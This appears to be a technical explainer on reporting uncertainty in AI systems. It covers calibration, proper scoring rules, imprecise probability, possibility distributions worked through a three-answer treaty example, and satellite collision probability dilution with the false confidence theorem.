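# Possibility theory and imprecise probability for reporting the uncertainty of AI systems

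## What a calibrated probability says and what it leaves out

An AI system that reports how sure it is usually gives one number. For example, an assistant might say what year a treaty took effect and add that it is "80 percent sure". Imprecise probability covers methods that allow a set or range of probabilities instead. Possibility theory, one of these methods, grades each outcome from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (not ruled out at all). Researchers in statistics, engineering and philosophy developed both because they were dissatisfied with using a single probability.

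### Calibration

Nobody can check "80 percent sure" against a single answer, because the treaty either took effect that year or did not. The number can be tested only over many answers. A system is calibrated if about 80 percent of the claims it marks as 80 percent are true, and the same holds at every other level it uses. Here are 100 hypothetical answers from an assistant with three levels of confidence.

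| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.10 |

The 90 percent row looks overconfident, but it has only 30 answers, and luck alone would produce a shortfall this large about 7 percent of the time. The expected calibration error summarizes the whole table by multiplying each row's gap by its share of the answers and adding the results: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.04. The weights keep a nearly empty row from dominating the result. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) offers the largest gap, here 0.10, as an alternative for risk-averse applications.

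Real systems produce confidences such as 0.78 and 0.83, so an analyst has to sort them into bins before calculating the calibration error, and the choice of bins changes the result. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an error of 0.104. Ten bins give 0.18 for the same predictions, or 0.24 if a confidence of exactly 0.70 goes in the higher of the two bins it borders.

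A worse problem than binning is that an assistant can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the table, 75 of the 100 answers are correct. An assistant that attached "75 percent" to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its user would not know which answers to double-check. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) gives a weather version of this example, in which one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day and another gives only 0 or 100 percent and is always right. If it rains on half the days, both are calibrated, but the second is better because it also separates rainy days from dry ones, a property called refinement.

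This is because calibration gives the number of events that will occur without identifying them, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains. Höltgen's definition requires only that the stated probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. The probabilities stated by the assistant in the table add up to 79 correct answers, and it gave 75. A reliable count is enough to predict the total payoff when every correct answer is worth the same, but it is little help to someone who needs the date of a single treaty.

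### A score that rewards honesty and information

Weather forecasters ran into this long ago, along with a second difficulty, which is that a badly chosen score tempts them to report something other than what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a penalty without that temptation. Code the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the stated probability, and square the difference. (Brier added the squares for rain and for no rain, so the original scores run from 0 to 2. The version used here counts rain only and runs from 0 to 1.)

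Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.8 and considers stating some number q. The penalty it expects is

0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × q² = 0.16 + (q − 0.8)².

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.16, when the forecaster states 0.8. It is 0.17 for stating 0.9 and 0.20 for stating either 0.6 or 1. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true probability. A plausible rule can be improper. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 for stating 0.8 and only 0.20 for stating 1.

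The Brier score also depends on refinement. The assistant in the table scores 0.181, slightly better than the 0.1875 of the one that always states 75 percent, even though only the second is calibrated. The 0.181 is the sum of 0.0035 for miscalibration and 0.1775 for the mix of right and wrong answers within each row. In Brier's own example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on the two-sided scale. It rained three times out of ten, so a constant forecast of 30 percent would have scored 0.42.

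### Two kinds of 50 percent

A single probability can be honestly reported, calibrated and informative without showing how much evidence it rests on. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen about five thousand heads gives the next toss a 50 percent chance of heads. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the example of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who knows no Swahili has no reason to favour either answer, and so also gives each one 50 percent. The paper quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing them to be equal "two quite different states of knowledge". A dictionary can remove the uncertainty about kichwa (it means head), but no reference work can remove the uncertainty about the next toss.

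Treating ignorance as equal likelihood has a second defect, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a cube whose side is known only to be between 1 and 3 centimetres. If all lengths are equally likely, the side is under 2 centimetres with probability 50 percent. But the volume is between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres, and if all volumes are equally likely, it is under 8 with probability 27 percent. A cube has a side under 2 centimetres exactly when its volume is under 8 cubic centimetres, so the two probabilities should be equal. They differ because the analyst, knowing no more in one case than in the other, assumed equal likelihood for length in the first and for volume in the second.

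Researchers call the coin's kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance or ambiguity in the matter itself, and the kichwa kind epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. The boundary depends on what one is prepared to model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin as an example. Anyone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and the uncertainty would turn out to have been epistemic. In their lecture slides *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026) print a string of numbers that begins 116, 304, 194, 341 and looks like noise. Each number is the remainder when the previous number, multiplied by 237, is divided by 971. Someone who does not know the rule cannot tell how much of the apparent randomness is real.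 The same slides point out that a single probability that a language model puts into words, such as the assistant's "80 percent sure", does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

Researchers disagree about how to define the split more exactly. On the usual account, which *JUCAL* (2026) follows, epistemic uncertainty is the part that should shrink as training data accumulate. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this cannot be the definition. Its counterexample is an uncertainty that no amount of the available kind of data reduces but that one observation of another kind removes, just as no number of photographs of a sealed box will show what is inside. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more broadly that researchers use two words for more than two concepts. Measurement is also unsettled, because unfamiliar inputs ought to show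 up as high epistemic uncertainty, but *Position* (2026) cites experiments in which common aleatoric measures detect them better. The contrast between the coin and kichwa still holds, but it is worth asking how a figure labelled "epistemic uncertainty" in a product's documentation was computed.

### Sets of probabilities

Imprecise probability gives the well-tested coin the single value 0.5 and a coin of unknown bias every value from 0 to 1. A credal set is the set of probability distributions that a report leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion. If three members give the assistant's treaty date probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, its lower probability is 0.60, its upper probability is 0.85, and the interval between them is its range. The same members give the claim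 that the date is wrong probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, so its range is 0.15 to 0.40. The upper probability of a claim is always 1 minus the lower probability of its denial. Theorists usually take credal sets to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

The two lower probabilities, 0.60 and 0.15, add up to 0.75, whereas single probabilities for the two outcomes would add up to 1. The missing 0.25 is the width of the range, and it can be read as a measure of how much evidence is lacking. But a wide range can also come from conflicting evidence, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other.

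A credal set can contain more information than a list of probability ranges. For example, if an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, the probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. But the probability of drawing "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, because any distribution in the set that assigns more probability to blue assigns equally less to yellow. Someone who had only the ranges for the single colours and added them up would miss this.

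The vacuous report is the extreme case. It rules nothing out and gives every uncertain event the range from 0 to 1. It is the honest report for a reader who knows no Swahili, but any system can also use it to avoid committing to an answer, and no outcome can contradict it.

These ideas go back at least to 1854, when the mathematician George Boole set out to reconcile logic with probability. In passages from 1921 collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Keynes argued that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. He also held that the weight of evidence grows as more evidence comes in, whichever way the probability moves. The statistician C. A. B. Smith developed lower and upper probabilities in 1961. From the 1970s the philosopher Isaac Levi defended convex credal sets, and insisted that people may refuse to name a number out of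 "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one, rather than out of confusion. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* brought the mathematics together and established the name.

### Ranges, intervals and distributions over probabilities

A weather forecast can report uncertainty in three ways that look similar. "Tomorrow's high will be between 18 and 24 degrees, with 90 percent probability" gives an interval for an unknown quantity and a single precise probability that the interval contains it. A thermometer can show whether the high fell within the interval. "The probability of rain is between 30 and 60 percent" gives a range of probabilities. We can observe whether it rains, but no instrument can measure the probability itself. "The chance of rain is most likely near 45 percent, and there is one chance in ten that it exceeds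 60" describes a probability distribution over probabilities, also known as a second-order probability.

Confidence intervals and imprecise probabilities are easiest to confuse when the unknown quantity is itself a chance. Ten thousand tosses of a coin might yield a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.51 for its bias. The 95 percent describes the method that produced the interval. An imprecise probability of heads from 0.49 to 0.51 has no such percentage, and it doesn't imply that values in the middle of the range are more likely than those at the ends.

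Many statisticians would use a distribution over probabilities, a Bayesian approach that provides much of what critics of the single number ask for. For the well-tested coin, the distribution is a narrow spike at one half. For the unknown coin, it might be flat, with every bias equally likely. After one more head, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.50005 for the tested coin and from 1/2 to 2/3 for the unknown coin. A Bayesian system therefore represents the difference between knowledge and ignorance, but it loses that difference when it reports a single probability, which is an average over the distribution. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that the spike and the flat distribution both average to exactly 1/2. The loss matters to someone who could wait, decline or look for more data, though they grant that it may not matter to someone who must decide immediately.

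The system could publish its whole distribution over the coin's bias, but a flat distribution is more definite than it seems. It implies that two tosses of the unknown coin both land heads with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin, and a person who knew nothing about the coin would have no grounds for 1/3. With the set of all possible biases, the probability of two heads ranges from 0 to 1, which seems closer to the truth.

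That set has a serious weakness of its own, because it includes opinions that no data can change. For example, someone completely certain that the coin lands heads one time in a hundred learns nothing from tosses. After 100 heads in a row, the flat distribution gives the next head a probability of 101/102, or about 99 percent, but the range from the all-inclusive set still runs from 0 to 1. To learn anything from data, the builder of a credal set has to leave some opinions out at the start and defend that choice.

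## A possibility distribution worked out on a question with three answers

A possibility distribution is one way to decide which opinions to leave out of a credal set. Suppose an assistant has narrowed the year a treaty took effect to three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, exactly one of which is right. It reports a possibility of 1 for *a*, 0.4 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*. Conformal prediction is one method of computing such numbers from data, but for now we take them as given. They add up to 1.5, which is allowed because possibilities, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1. However, at least one of them must equal 1. If all three were lower, the evidence would count against every answer, which would contradict the assumption that one of them is right.

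A possibility of 1 means that nothing counts against *a*, which is much weaker than saying that *a* is certain. Martin and Patel (2026), in *Probabilistic approximations of possibility measures and fiducial inference for discrete models*, point out that only small values are informative. A reader learns more from hearing that an answer is implausible than from hearing that it is plausible.

### Possibility and necessity

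An event is any set of answers, such as "*b* or *c*". A possibility measure, written Π, gives each event a degree from 0 to 1 and obeys three axioms:

- Π(none of the answers) = 0
- Π(*a*, *b* or *c*) = 1
- Π(A or B) = the larger of Π(A) and Π(B)

The third axiom takes the maximum of the possibilities of two events, whereas probability theory adds the numbers for events that cannot both happen. Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, explains the maximum by what is needed to rule an event out. To rule out "*b* or *c*", the evidence has to rule out both answers, so the event is as possible as the more possible of the two. Its possibility is 0.4, whereas adding would give 0.5.

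The necessity of an event is the degree to which the evidence rules out everything else, and it equals 1 minus the possibility of the event's complement. The complement of *a* is "*b* or *c*", which has possibility 0.4, so the necessity of *a* is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

| Event | Possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| none of the answers | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 0 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0 |
| *a* or *b* | 1 | 0.9 |
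| *a* or *c* | 1 | 0.6 |
| *b* or *c* | 0.4 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* or *c* | 1 | 1 |

Necessity has a matching rule for "and", which is that the necessity of two events together is the smaller of their necessities. For example, "*a* or *b*" has necessity 0.9 and "*a* or *c*" has necessity 0.6, and the only answer that satisfies both, *a*, has necessity 0.6. Possibility has no such rule, since "*a* or *c*" has possibility 1 and "*b* or *c*" has possibility 0.4, but the answer they share, *c*, has possibility 0.1 rather than 0.4.

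Assigning a low possibility is a stronger commitment than it looks, because the possibility of an event is the maximum of the possibilities of its answers. If the assistant had ten unlikely answers in place of *c* and gave each a possibility of 0.1, the event that any of the ten is right would also have a possibility of 0.1. The ten together would then have at most a 10 percent chance of including the right answer, whereas if each were only limited to 10 percent separately, their chances could add up to 100 percent.

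### Surprise, fuzzy sets and upper probabilities

*Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) describes how several people came to graded possibility from different fields. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist G. L. S. Shackle described expectations by how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. Potential surprise rises as possibility falls, so *b* would have a potential surprise of 0.6 and *c* one of 0.9. The philosopher David Lewis ranked possible worlds by their closeness to a reference world to analyse statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

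Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy sets as a basis for a theory of possibility*, named the theory and derived it from fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. This origin still leads to confusion between possibility and partial truth. In Zadeh's example, an age of 28 fits the word "young" to a degree of about 0.7. If we know that John is 28, his age is certain, and the 0.7 describes how well the vague word "young" fits it. If we know only that John is young, the same 0.7 becomes the possibility that he is 28. The treaty question involves uncertainty but no vagueness. Answer *b* is either right or wrong, so a possibility of 0.4 does not mean that it is 40 percent true.

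Zadeh also interpreted possibility physically, as how easily something can happen. In his example, Hans can easily eat three eggs for breakfast, so eating three has a possibility of 1, but its probability is only 0.1 because he usually eats two. Eating eight has a possibility of 0.2 and a probability of 0. Zadeh connected the two scales only loosely, in that making an event less possible tends to make it less probable, but an improbable event can still be fully possible.

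Dubois and Prade, who developed much of the theory from the 1980s onwards, use a stricter connection, in which the probability of every event lies between its necessity and its possibility. Possibility is then an upper probability and necessity a lower one, as Robin Giles had proposed in 1982. De Cooman and Aeyels (1999), in *Supremum preserving upper probabilities*, studied how possibility measures fit into Walley's general theory of imprecise probability. Other work uses only the order of the degrees, so 1, 0.4 and 0.1 mean the same as 1, 0.9 and 0.8. From here on, this report treats the degrees as limits on probabilities, so their exact values matter.

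### The probabilities that remain open

The credal set of a possibility distribution contains every probability distribution P for which P(A) is at most Π(A), whatever the event A. The table of events supplies all the limits. Those equal to 1 exclude nothing, and three others remain:

- P(*b*) ≤ 0.4
- P(*c*) ≤ 0.1
- P(*b*) + P(*c*) ≤ 0.4

The limit on *b* alone follows from the limit on *b* and *c* together, so only two conditions are needed. The lower limits add no further conditions, because each follows from the upper limit on the complement.

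On a graph with the probability of *b* on one axis and that of *c* on the other, the two conditions enclose a four-sided region. Its corners, with the probabilities in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, are:

- (1, 0, 0), where *b* and *c* get nothing
- (0.6, 0.4, 0), where *b* takes the whole shared allowance of 0.4
- (0.9, 0, 0.1), where *c* takes its maximum and *b* gets nothing
- (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where *c* takes its maximum and *b* takes what is left of the 0.4

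Every other member of the set is a weighted average of these four, so the four determine the ranges, which are 0.6 to 1 for *a*, 0 to 0.4 for *b*, and 0 to 0.1 for *c*. These match the necessities and possibilities in the table, so no limit is looser than necessary. Theorists call upper probabilities with this property coherent, and *On the connection between probability boxes and possibility measures* (Troffaes, Miranda and Destercke, 2011) gives a short proof that possibility measures always have it.

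With three answers, the ranges for the single answers determine the whole credal set, because the complement of any pair is a single answer. This may not hold with four answers. If their possibilities are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the last two can have a combined probability of at most 0.2. The probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.2, 0.2) fall within the range for every single answer but give the last two a total of 0.4, so they are outside the set.

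### A membership test that is also a calibration test

A probability distribution P belongs to the credal set exactly when, for every level t from 0 to 1, the outcomes with possibility at most t have a total probability of at most t. This test is much shorter than checking P against the limit for every event, since 20 answers make more than a million events. Martin and Patel credit the result to Couso, Montes and Gil, who published it in 2001.

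For the proof, suppose first that P belongs to the credal set, and collect all the outcomes with possibility at most t. By the maximum axiom, the collection has possibility at most t, so its probability under P is also at most t, and P passes the test. Now suppose instead that P passes the test at every level. Take any event A and let t be its possibility. Every outcome in A has possibility at most t, so A lies inside the collection for that t. The collection has probability at most t, so P(A) is at most t, as the credal set requires.

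In the example, the test only needs to be checked at the levels 0.1 and 0.4: *c* can have a probability of at most 0.1, and *b* and *c* together can have at most 0.4. The distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) passes, because *c* has 0.1 and *b* and *c* together have 0.3. The distribution (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) fails because *b* and *c* together have 0.45, even though neither exceeds its own limit.

The test becomes a calibration condition when P stands for actual frequencies. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and gives the same three degrees each time, with *a* standing for whichever answer it favours. The frequencies lie in the credal set if *c* is right at most 100 times and *b* or *c* at most 400 times. An evaluator can check this by recording the possibility the assistant gave to each correct answer. Apart from luck, that number should be 0.1 or less in at most 10 percent of cases, and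 0.4 or less in at most 40 percent. The same check works when the degrees vary from question to question, although a pass on the pooled record can hide failures that offset each other, as in ordinary calibration.

When a hypothesis is true, its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time. Martin, Singer and Williams (2025), in *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression*, note that the possibility of the true outcome behaves in the same way under every distribution in the credal set. The guarantee extends from single answers to all claims. A true claim always includes the right answer, so its possibility is at least as high as that answer's. If the right answer's possibility is α or less at most a fraction α of the time, the same limit holds for every true claim. This property is validity, which Raner and others require of possibility distributions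 computed from data. A reader who dismisses every claim with an upper probability of 0.1 or less will dismiss a true one at most 10 percent of the time, even if the reader chooses which claims to examine after seeing the numbers.

Validity is one-sided, unlike calibration for a single probability. An assistant that says "80 percent" and is right 95 percent of the time is miscalibrated, but if it gives its favoured answer a range of 0.8 to 1, the same record is consistent with validity. The vacuous report, which gives every answer a possibility of 1, is always valid because it never contains a small number. Reports therefore have to be judged on how informative they are as well as on whether they are valid. Dubois and Prade call one distribution at least as specific as another if none of its degrees is higher than the other's for the same answer. The degrees 1, 0.3 and 0.1 are more specific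 than 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and would be preferable if they were also valid. When neither of two valid methods is always more specific, Raner proposes other comparisons, such as the average size of the sets of values they fail to rule out.

### Nested answer sets

The two conditions on the credal set can also be written as lower bounds. If *b* and *c* together have a probability of at most 0.4, then *a* has at least 0.6. If *c* has at most 0.1, then "*a* or *b*" has at least 0.9. The possibility distribution is therefore equivalent to two statements that an expert might make without knowing the theory: "I am at least 60 percent sure that it is *a*, and at least 90 percent sure that it is *a* or *b*." The sets {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} are nested, meaning that the second contains the first.

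Dubois and Prade show how to turn such statements into a possibility distribution. Each statement limits the possibility of any answer outside its set to 1 minus the stated confidence, and each answer takes the lowest limit that applies to it. The statement about *a* limits *b* and *c* to 0.4. The statement about "*a* or *b*" lowers the limit on *c* to 0.1. No statement limits *a*, so its possibility is 1. In the same way, a forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 18 and 24 degrees with at least 90 percent probability gives every temperature in the interval a possibility of 1 and every other temperature 0.1. A second, wider interval with a higher confidence would add another step to the distribution.

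The recipe is safe only when the sets are nested. Suppose the expert is at least 90 percent sure of "*a* or *b*" and at least 80 percent sure of "*a* or *c*". The lowest upper limits on probability are then 0.2 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, and the maximum axiom gives "*b* or *c*" a possibility of 0.2. But the expert's two statements allow *b* and *c* to have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 at the same time, for a total of 0.3, so the possibility distribution would rule out probabilities that the expert had left open.

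One can picture the uncertainty as coming from a source that names *a* with probability 0.6, says only "*a* or *b*" with probability 0.3, and leaves all three answers open with probability 0.1. These probabilities are weights on the nested sets {*a*}, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. The possibility of an answer is the total weight of the sets that contain it: 1 for *a*, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for *b*, and 0.1 for *c*. The credal set contains every probability distribution that results from dividing each set's weight among its members. If all the weight goes to *a*, the result is (1, 0, 0). If the 0.3 goes to *b* and the 0.1 to *c*, it is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The theory of belief functions allows weights on any sets, and possibility distributions are the special case in which the sets are nested.

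### Converting a probability into a possibility

Suppose the assistant starts with precise probabilities of 0.6 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, and these must be converted to possibilities. The standard conversion sets each answer's possibility to the total probability of all the answers that are no more probable than it is. This gives 0.1 for *c*, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for *b*, and 1 for *a*, which is the distribution used throughout this example.

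No possibility distribution with the same ranking of the answers could be tighter and still allow for the original probabilities. The possibility of *c* must be at least 0.1. The possibility of *b* is also that of "*b* or *c*", so it must be at least 0.4. Martin and Patel state the general result that, among possibility distributions with a given ranking whose credal sets contain the original probabilities, the conversion yields the one with the smallest credal set. *Probability-Possibility Transformations, Triangular Fuzzy Sets, and Probabilistic Inequalities* (2004) presents the conversion as a generalization of the familiar practice of replacing a whole distribution with the best interval at a chosen confidence level. The possibility distribution keeps such a set for every level.

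But the conversion loses a good deal of information. The assistant began with a probability of exactly 0.3 for *b*, three times that of *c*. After the conversion, the probability of *b* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and the credal set includes (0.9, 0, 0.1), which makes *c* more probable than *b*. Over 1,000 such questions, *a* should be right about 600 times according to the original probabilities, while the possibilities allow anything from 600 to 1,000.

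The conversion can be reversed. The differences between successive degrees, starting from zero, are 0.1, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which are the original probabilities. Martin and Patel prove that differencing always undoes the conversion on a finite set of outcomes, and that the solution is unique when no two outcomes have the same possibility. However, an expert who would vouch only for the two nested sets would publish the same 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Anyone who receives the three numbers therefore needs to know where they came from, because differencing the expert's numbers would give probabilities more precise than the expert's judgment.

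Probabilities can also be converted to possibilities in another way. *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory* (Dubois, Prade and Smets, 2001) considers probabilities that a person reveals by betting. Equal odds would suit both the well-tested coin and the unfamiliar Swahili word "kichwa", so the odds do not determine the beliefs behind them. The paper assumes that a bettor splits the weight on each set of answers equally among its members, and derives the least informative beliefs that would produce the observed odds. These beliefs put weight only on nested sets. For odds of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights are 0.3 on *a*, 0.4 on "*a* or *b*", and 0.3 on all three answers, which gives possibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The range for *a* is then 0.3 to 1, compared with 0.6 to 1 under the standard conversion. The wider range suits someone who does not assume that the odds fully describe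 the bettor's beliefs, and the narrower one suits known frequencies.

### Storage and computation

Possibility distributions require far fewer numbers than most other descriptions of a credal set. *Relating practical representations of imprecise probabilities* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2007) compares how many numbers each kind requires. A generalized p-box sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each set in a nested sequence. A random set puts weights on sets that need not be nested.

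| Representation | Numbers for n outcomes | Numbers for 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility distribution | n | 20 |
| Generalized p-box | 2n | 40 |
| General random set | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

A credal set of no special form can be even worse, because there is no limit to how many corners it may have. To find the upper probability of an event, a program then has to search the corners or solve an optimization problem. With a possibility distribution, the program looks up the largest degree among the event's outcomes and never has to list the corners. The example has four corners, one for each set of answers that includes *a*, and a question with 20 answers and 20 different degrees would have 524,288.

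Bounds on averages are nearly as easy to compute. Suppose that a user relies on *a*, and that this costs nothing if *a* is right, 10 euros if the answer is *b* and 100 euros if it is *c*. The highest average cost that the credal set allows is the sum, over the nested sets, of each set's weight times the cost of its most expensive member: 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 13 euros. The corner (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) gives this average, and the other three corners give lower ones. Decision rules use such upper and lower averages.

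### Yes/no questions and the fair coin

This simplicity has a drawback, visible in the table of events, where every row has either a 1 under possibility or a 0 under necessity. The same holds for any possibility distribution, because an event and its complement together cover all the outcomes, so by the maximum axiom at least one of them has possibility 1. If the event does, its upper probability is 1, and if the complement does, the event's lower probability is 0. Troffaes and colleagues describe this as every event having a trivial bound on at least one side.

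A possibility distribution can therefore express "at least 60 percent" or "at most 40 percent", but never "between 40 and 60 percent". The three committee members gave the treaty date probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, a range of 0.60 to 0.85. The tightest possibility distribution that covers all three opinions gives the date a possibility of 1 and its denial a possibility of 0.4. This widens the range to 0.60 to 1, so a reader would no longer know that even the most confident member had doubts.

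Possibility distributions handle precise probabilities less well, and can represent one exactly only if it puts all the probability on a single outcome. For a fair coin, one option is to give heads a possibility of 1 and tails 0.5, which yields a range of 0.5 to 1 for heads and 0 to 0.5 for tails. Both ranges include the true probability of 0.5, but they favour heads for no reason. Treating the two sides alike means giving both a possibility of 1, which is the vacuous report. The well-tested coin then gets the same report as "kichwa", although telling those two apart was a main reason for using sets of probabilities.

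The standard conversion is also unstable near such ties. It turns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 into possibilities of 1 and 0.49, but it turns two probabilities of 0.50 into two possibilities of 1. A change of one percentage point therefore raises the upper probability of the second outcome from 0.49 to 1.

One repair is to use two possibility distributions and keep only the probabilities that both allow. If one gives heads 1 and tails 0.6, and the other gives heads 0.6 and tails 1, then heads must have a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Destercke and colleagues show that every generalized p-box is such a pair, which is why it takes twice as many numbers as a single distribution. The upper limit on the probability of a set of answers is also harder to calculate from a pair. If one distribution limits *a* to 0.2 and the other limits *c* to 0.3, "*a* or *c*" can have a probability of at most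 0.5, but each distribution gives it a possibility of 1. The smaller of the two possibilities is still a safe upper limit, but it can be far too high.

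## Satellite collision warnings and the false confidence theorem

A possibility distribution does badly on the fair coin, but the clearest practical argument in its favour also concerns a yes/no question, whether two satellites are about to collide. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argued that the standard collision probability can be most reassuring when the tracking data are worst. They also proved that the problem extends to almost any method that turns data into a probability distribution. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019, and statisticians and NASA's collision analysts have disputed its conclusions since.

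### A probability that falls as tracking gets worse

Two satellites usually pass each other so fast that their relative motion is close to a straight line. An analyst can look along that line and reduce the encounter to a flat plane, with one satellite at the origin and the other crossing the plane at an unknown point. Treating both satellites as spheres with a combined radius R, they collide if the crossing point is within R of the origin. The tracking data give an estimated crossing point at a distance D from the origin. The tracking error has a normal distribution with standard deviation S in each direction. (Real errors are larger in some directions than in others, but equal errors keep the formulas short.)

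The standard calculation centres a normal distribution with standard deviation S on the estimated point and finds how much of it falls inside the circle of radius R. Here are the results when the estimated distance is five times the combined radius, and the highest result any estimate could give.

| S/R | Collision probability at D/R = 5 | Highest possible collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 39% |
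| 2 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

The rise at the top of the middle column makes sense, because a larger error makes a predicted miss more likely to be a hit. Further down, the probability falls, an effect aerospace engineers call probability dilution. As S grows, the distribution spreads over a larger area while the collision circle stays the same size, so less of the distribution lies inside it.

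The last column comes from setting D to 0, which means that the best estimate is a head-on collision. In two dimensions, a normal distribution centred on the origin puts a share exp(−r²/2S²) of its probability farther out than r. The share inside the collision circle is therefore

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

At S/R = 10, the maximum collision probability is 1 − exp(−0.005), or about 0.5 percent, so the analyst will be at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites are safe, whatever the data. Satellites are metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, so Balch and colleagues describe ratios above ten as normal.

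Dilution would be correct if the orbits themselves were random. The paper gives the example of a tumbling satellite that is certain to be hit unless its faulty thruster pushes it in some random direction. A stronger push makes that satellite safer. Poorer tracking data can also lower the calculated collision probability, but they don't change the satellite's path. The calculation therefore treats epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatory.

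### How often the warning fails

Satellite operators know about dilution and react to very small probabilities. Balch and colleagues report that NASA's collision analysts treated anything above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk, and work out how often this threshold would catch a real head-on collision. When S is much larger than R, the collision probability is close to

(R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

Only the second factor depends on the estimate. In a head-on collision the true distance is 0, so the estimated distance D is entirely tracking error. The second factor is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a threshold T, the alarm goes off when that factor is above 2TS²/R². The chance of detection is therefore 1 − 2TS²/R², or zero if this is negative.

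With T = 0.00044, a head-on collision has a 91.2 percent chance of setting off the alarm at S/R = 10 and a 64.8 percent chance at S/R = 20. Above a ratio of about 33.7, the chance is zero. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, this means that no head-on collision can set off the alarm unless the tracking error is below about 170 metres. NASA now uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which raises the chance to 98 percent at S/R = 10 and 92 percent at S/R = 20, and moves the cut-off to a ratio of about 71.

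In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied a version of this formula to the encounters of three real missions from 2021 to 2024, using the lower threshold and the data available one day before each encounter. On average, it would have caught 71 percent of head-on collisions for the Terra satellite, 70 percent for NOAA 20 and 39 percent for the Fermi telescope. These figures leave out debris too small to track. Two of the three authors work on NASA's side of the dispute, which makes the low figures more persuasive.

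### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues call a method falsely confident if it has a high chance of giving a high probability to some particular false claim. Their theorem covers methods that turn data into a probability distribution over a continuous quantity, provided the distribution has a density with a finite peak. For any such method, whatever the true value is, there is a false claim that gets at least 95 percent probability from at least 99 percent of the data sets that could arise. The same holds if 95 and 99 are replaced by any other percentages below 100.

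1. The peak of the density may vary with the data. Find a height h that the peak does not exceed in at least 99 percent of data sets.
2. Draw a region around the true value with an area of 0.05/h.
3. The probability of a region is at most its area times the height of the peak. In at least 99 percent of data sets, the region therefore gets a probability of at most 0.05.
4. The probabilities of the region and of everything outside it add up to 1, so the claim "the true value is outside this region" gets at least 0.95. That claim is false, because the region surrounds the true value.

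For the satellites, the peak is always 1/(2πS²), so the region can be a circle with a radius of 0.32 times S. If S is 100 metres, a circle with a 32-metre radius around the true crossing point always gets a probability of less than 5 percent. If the satellites are going to hit head-on, the collision circle is a region of this kind, and its radius R of 10 metres is smaller than the 32 metres allowed. Collecting more data shrinks the region in step 2 but does not invalidate the proof.

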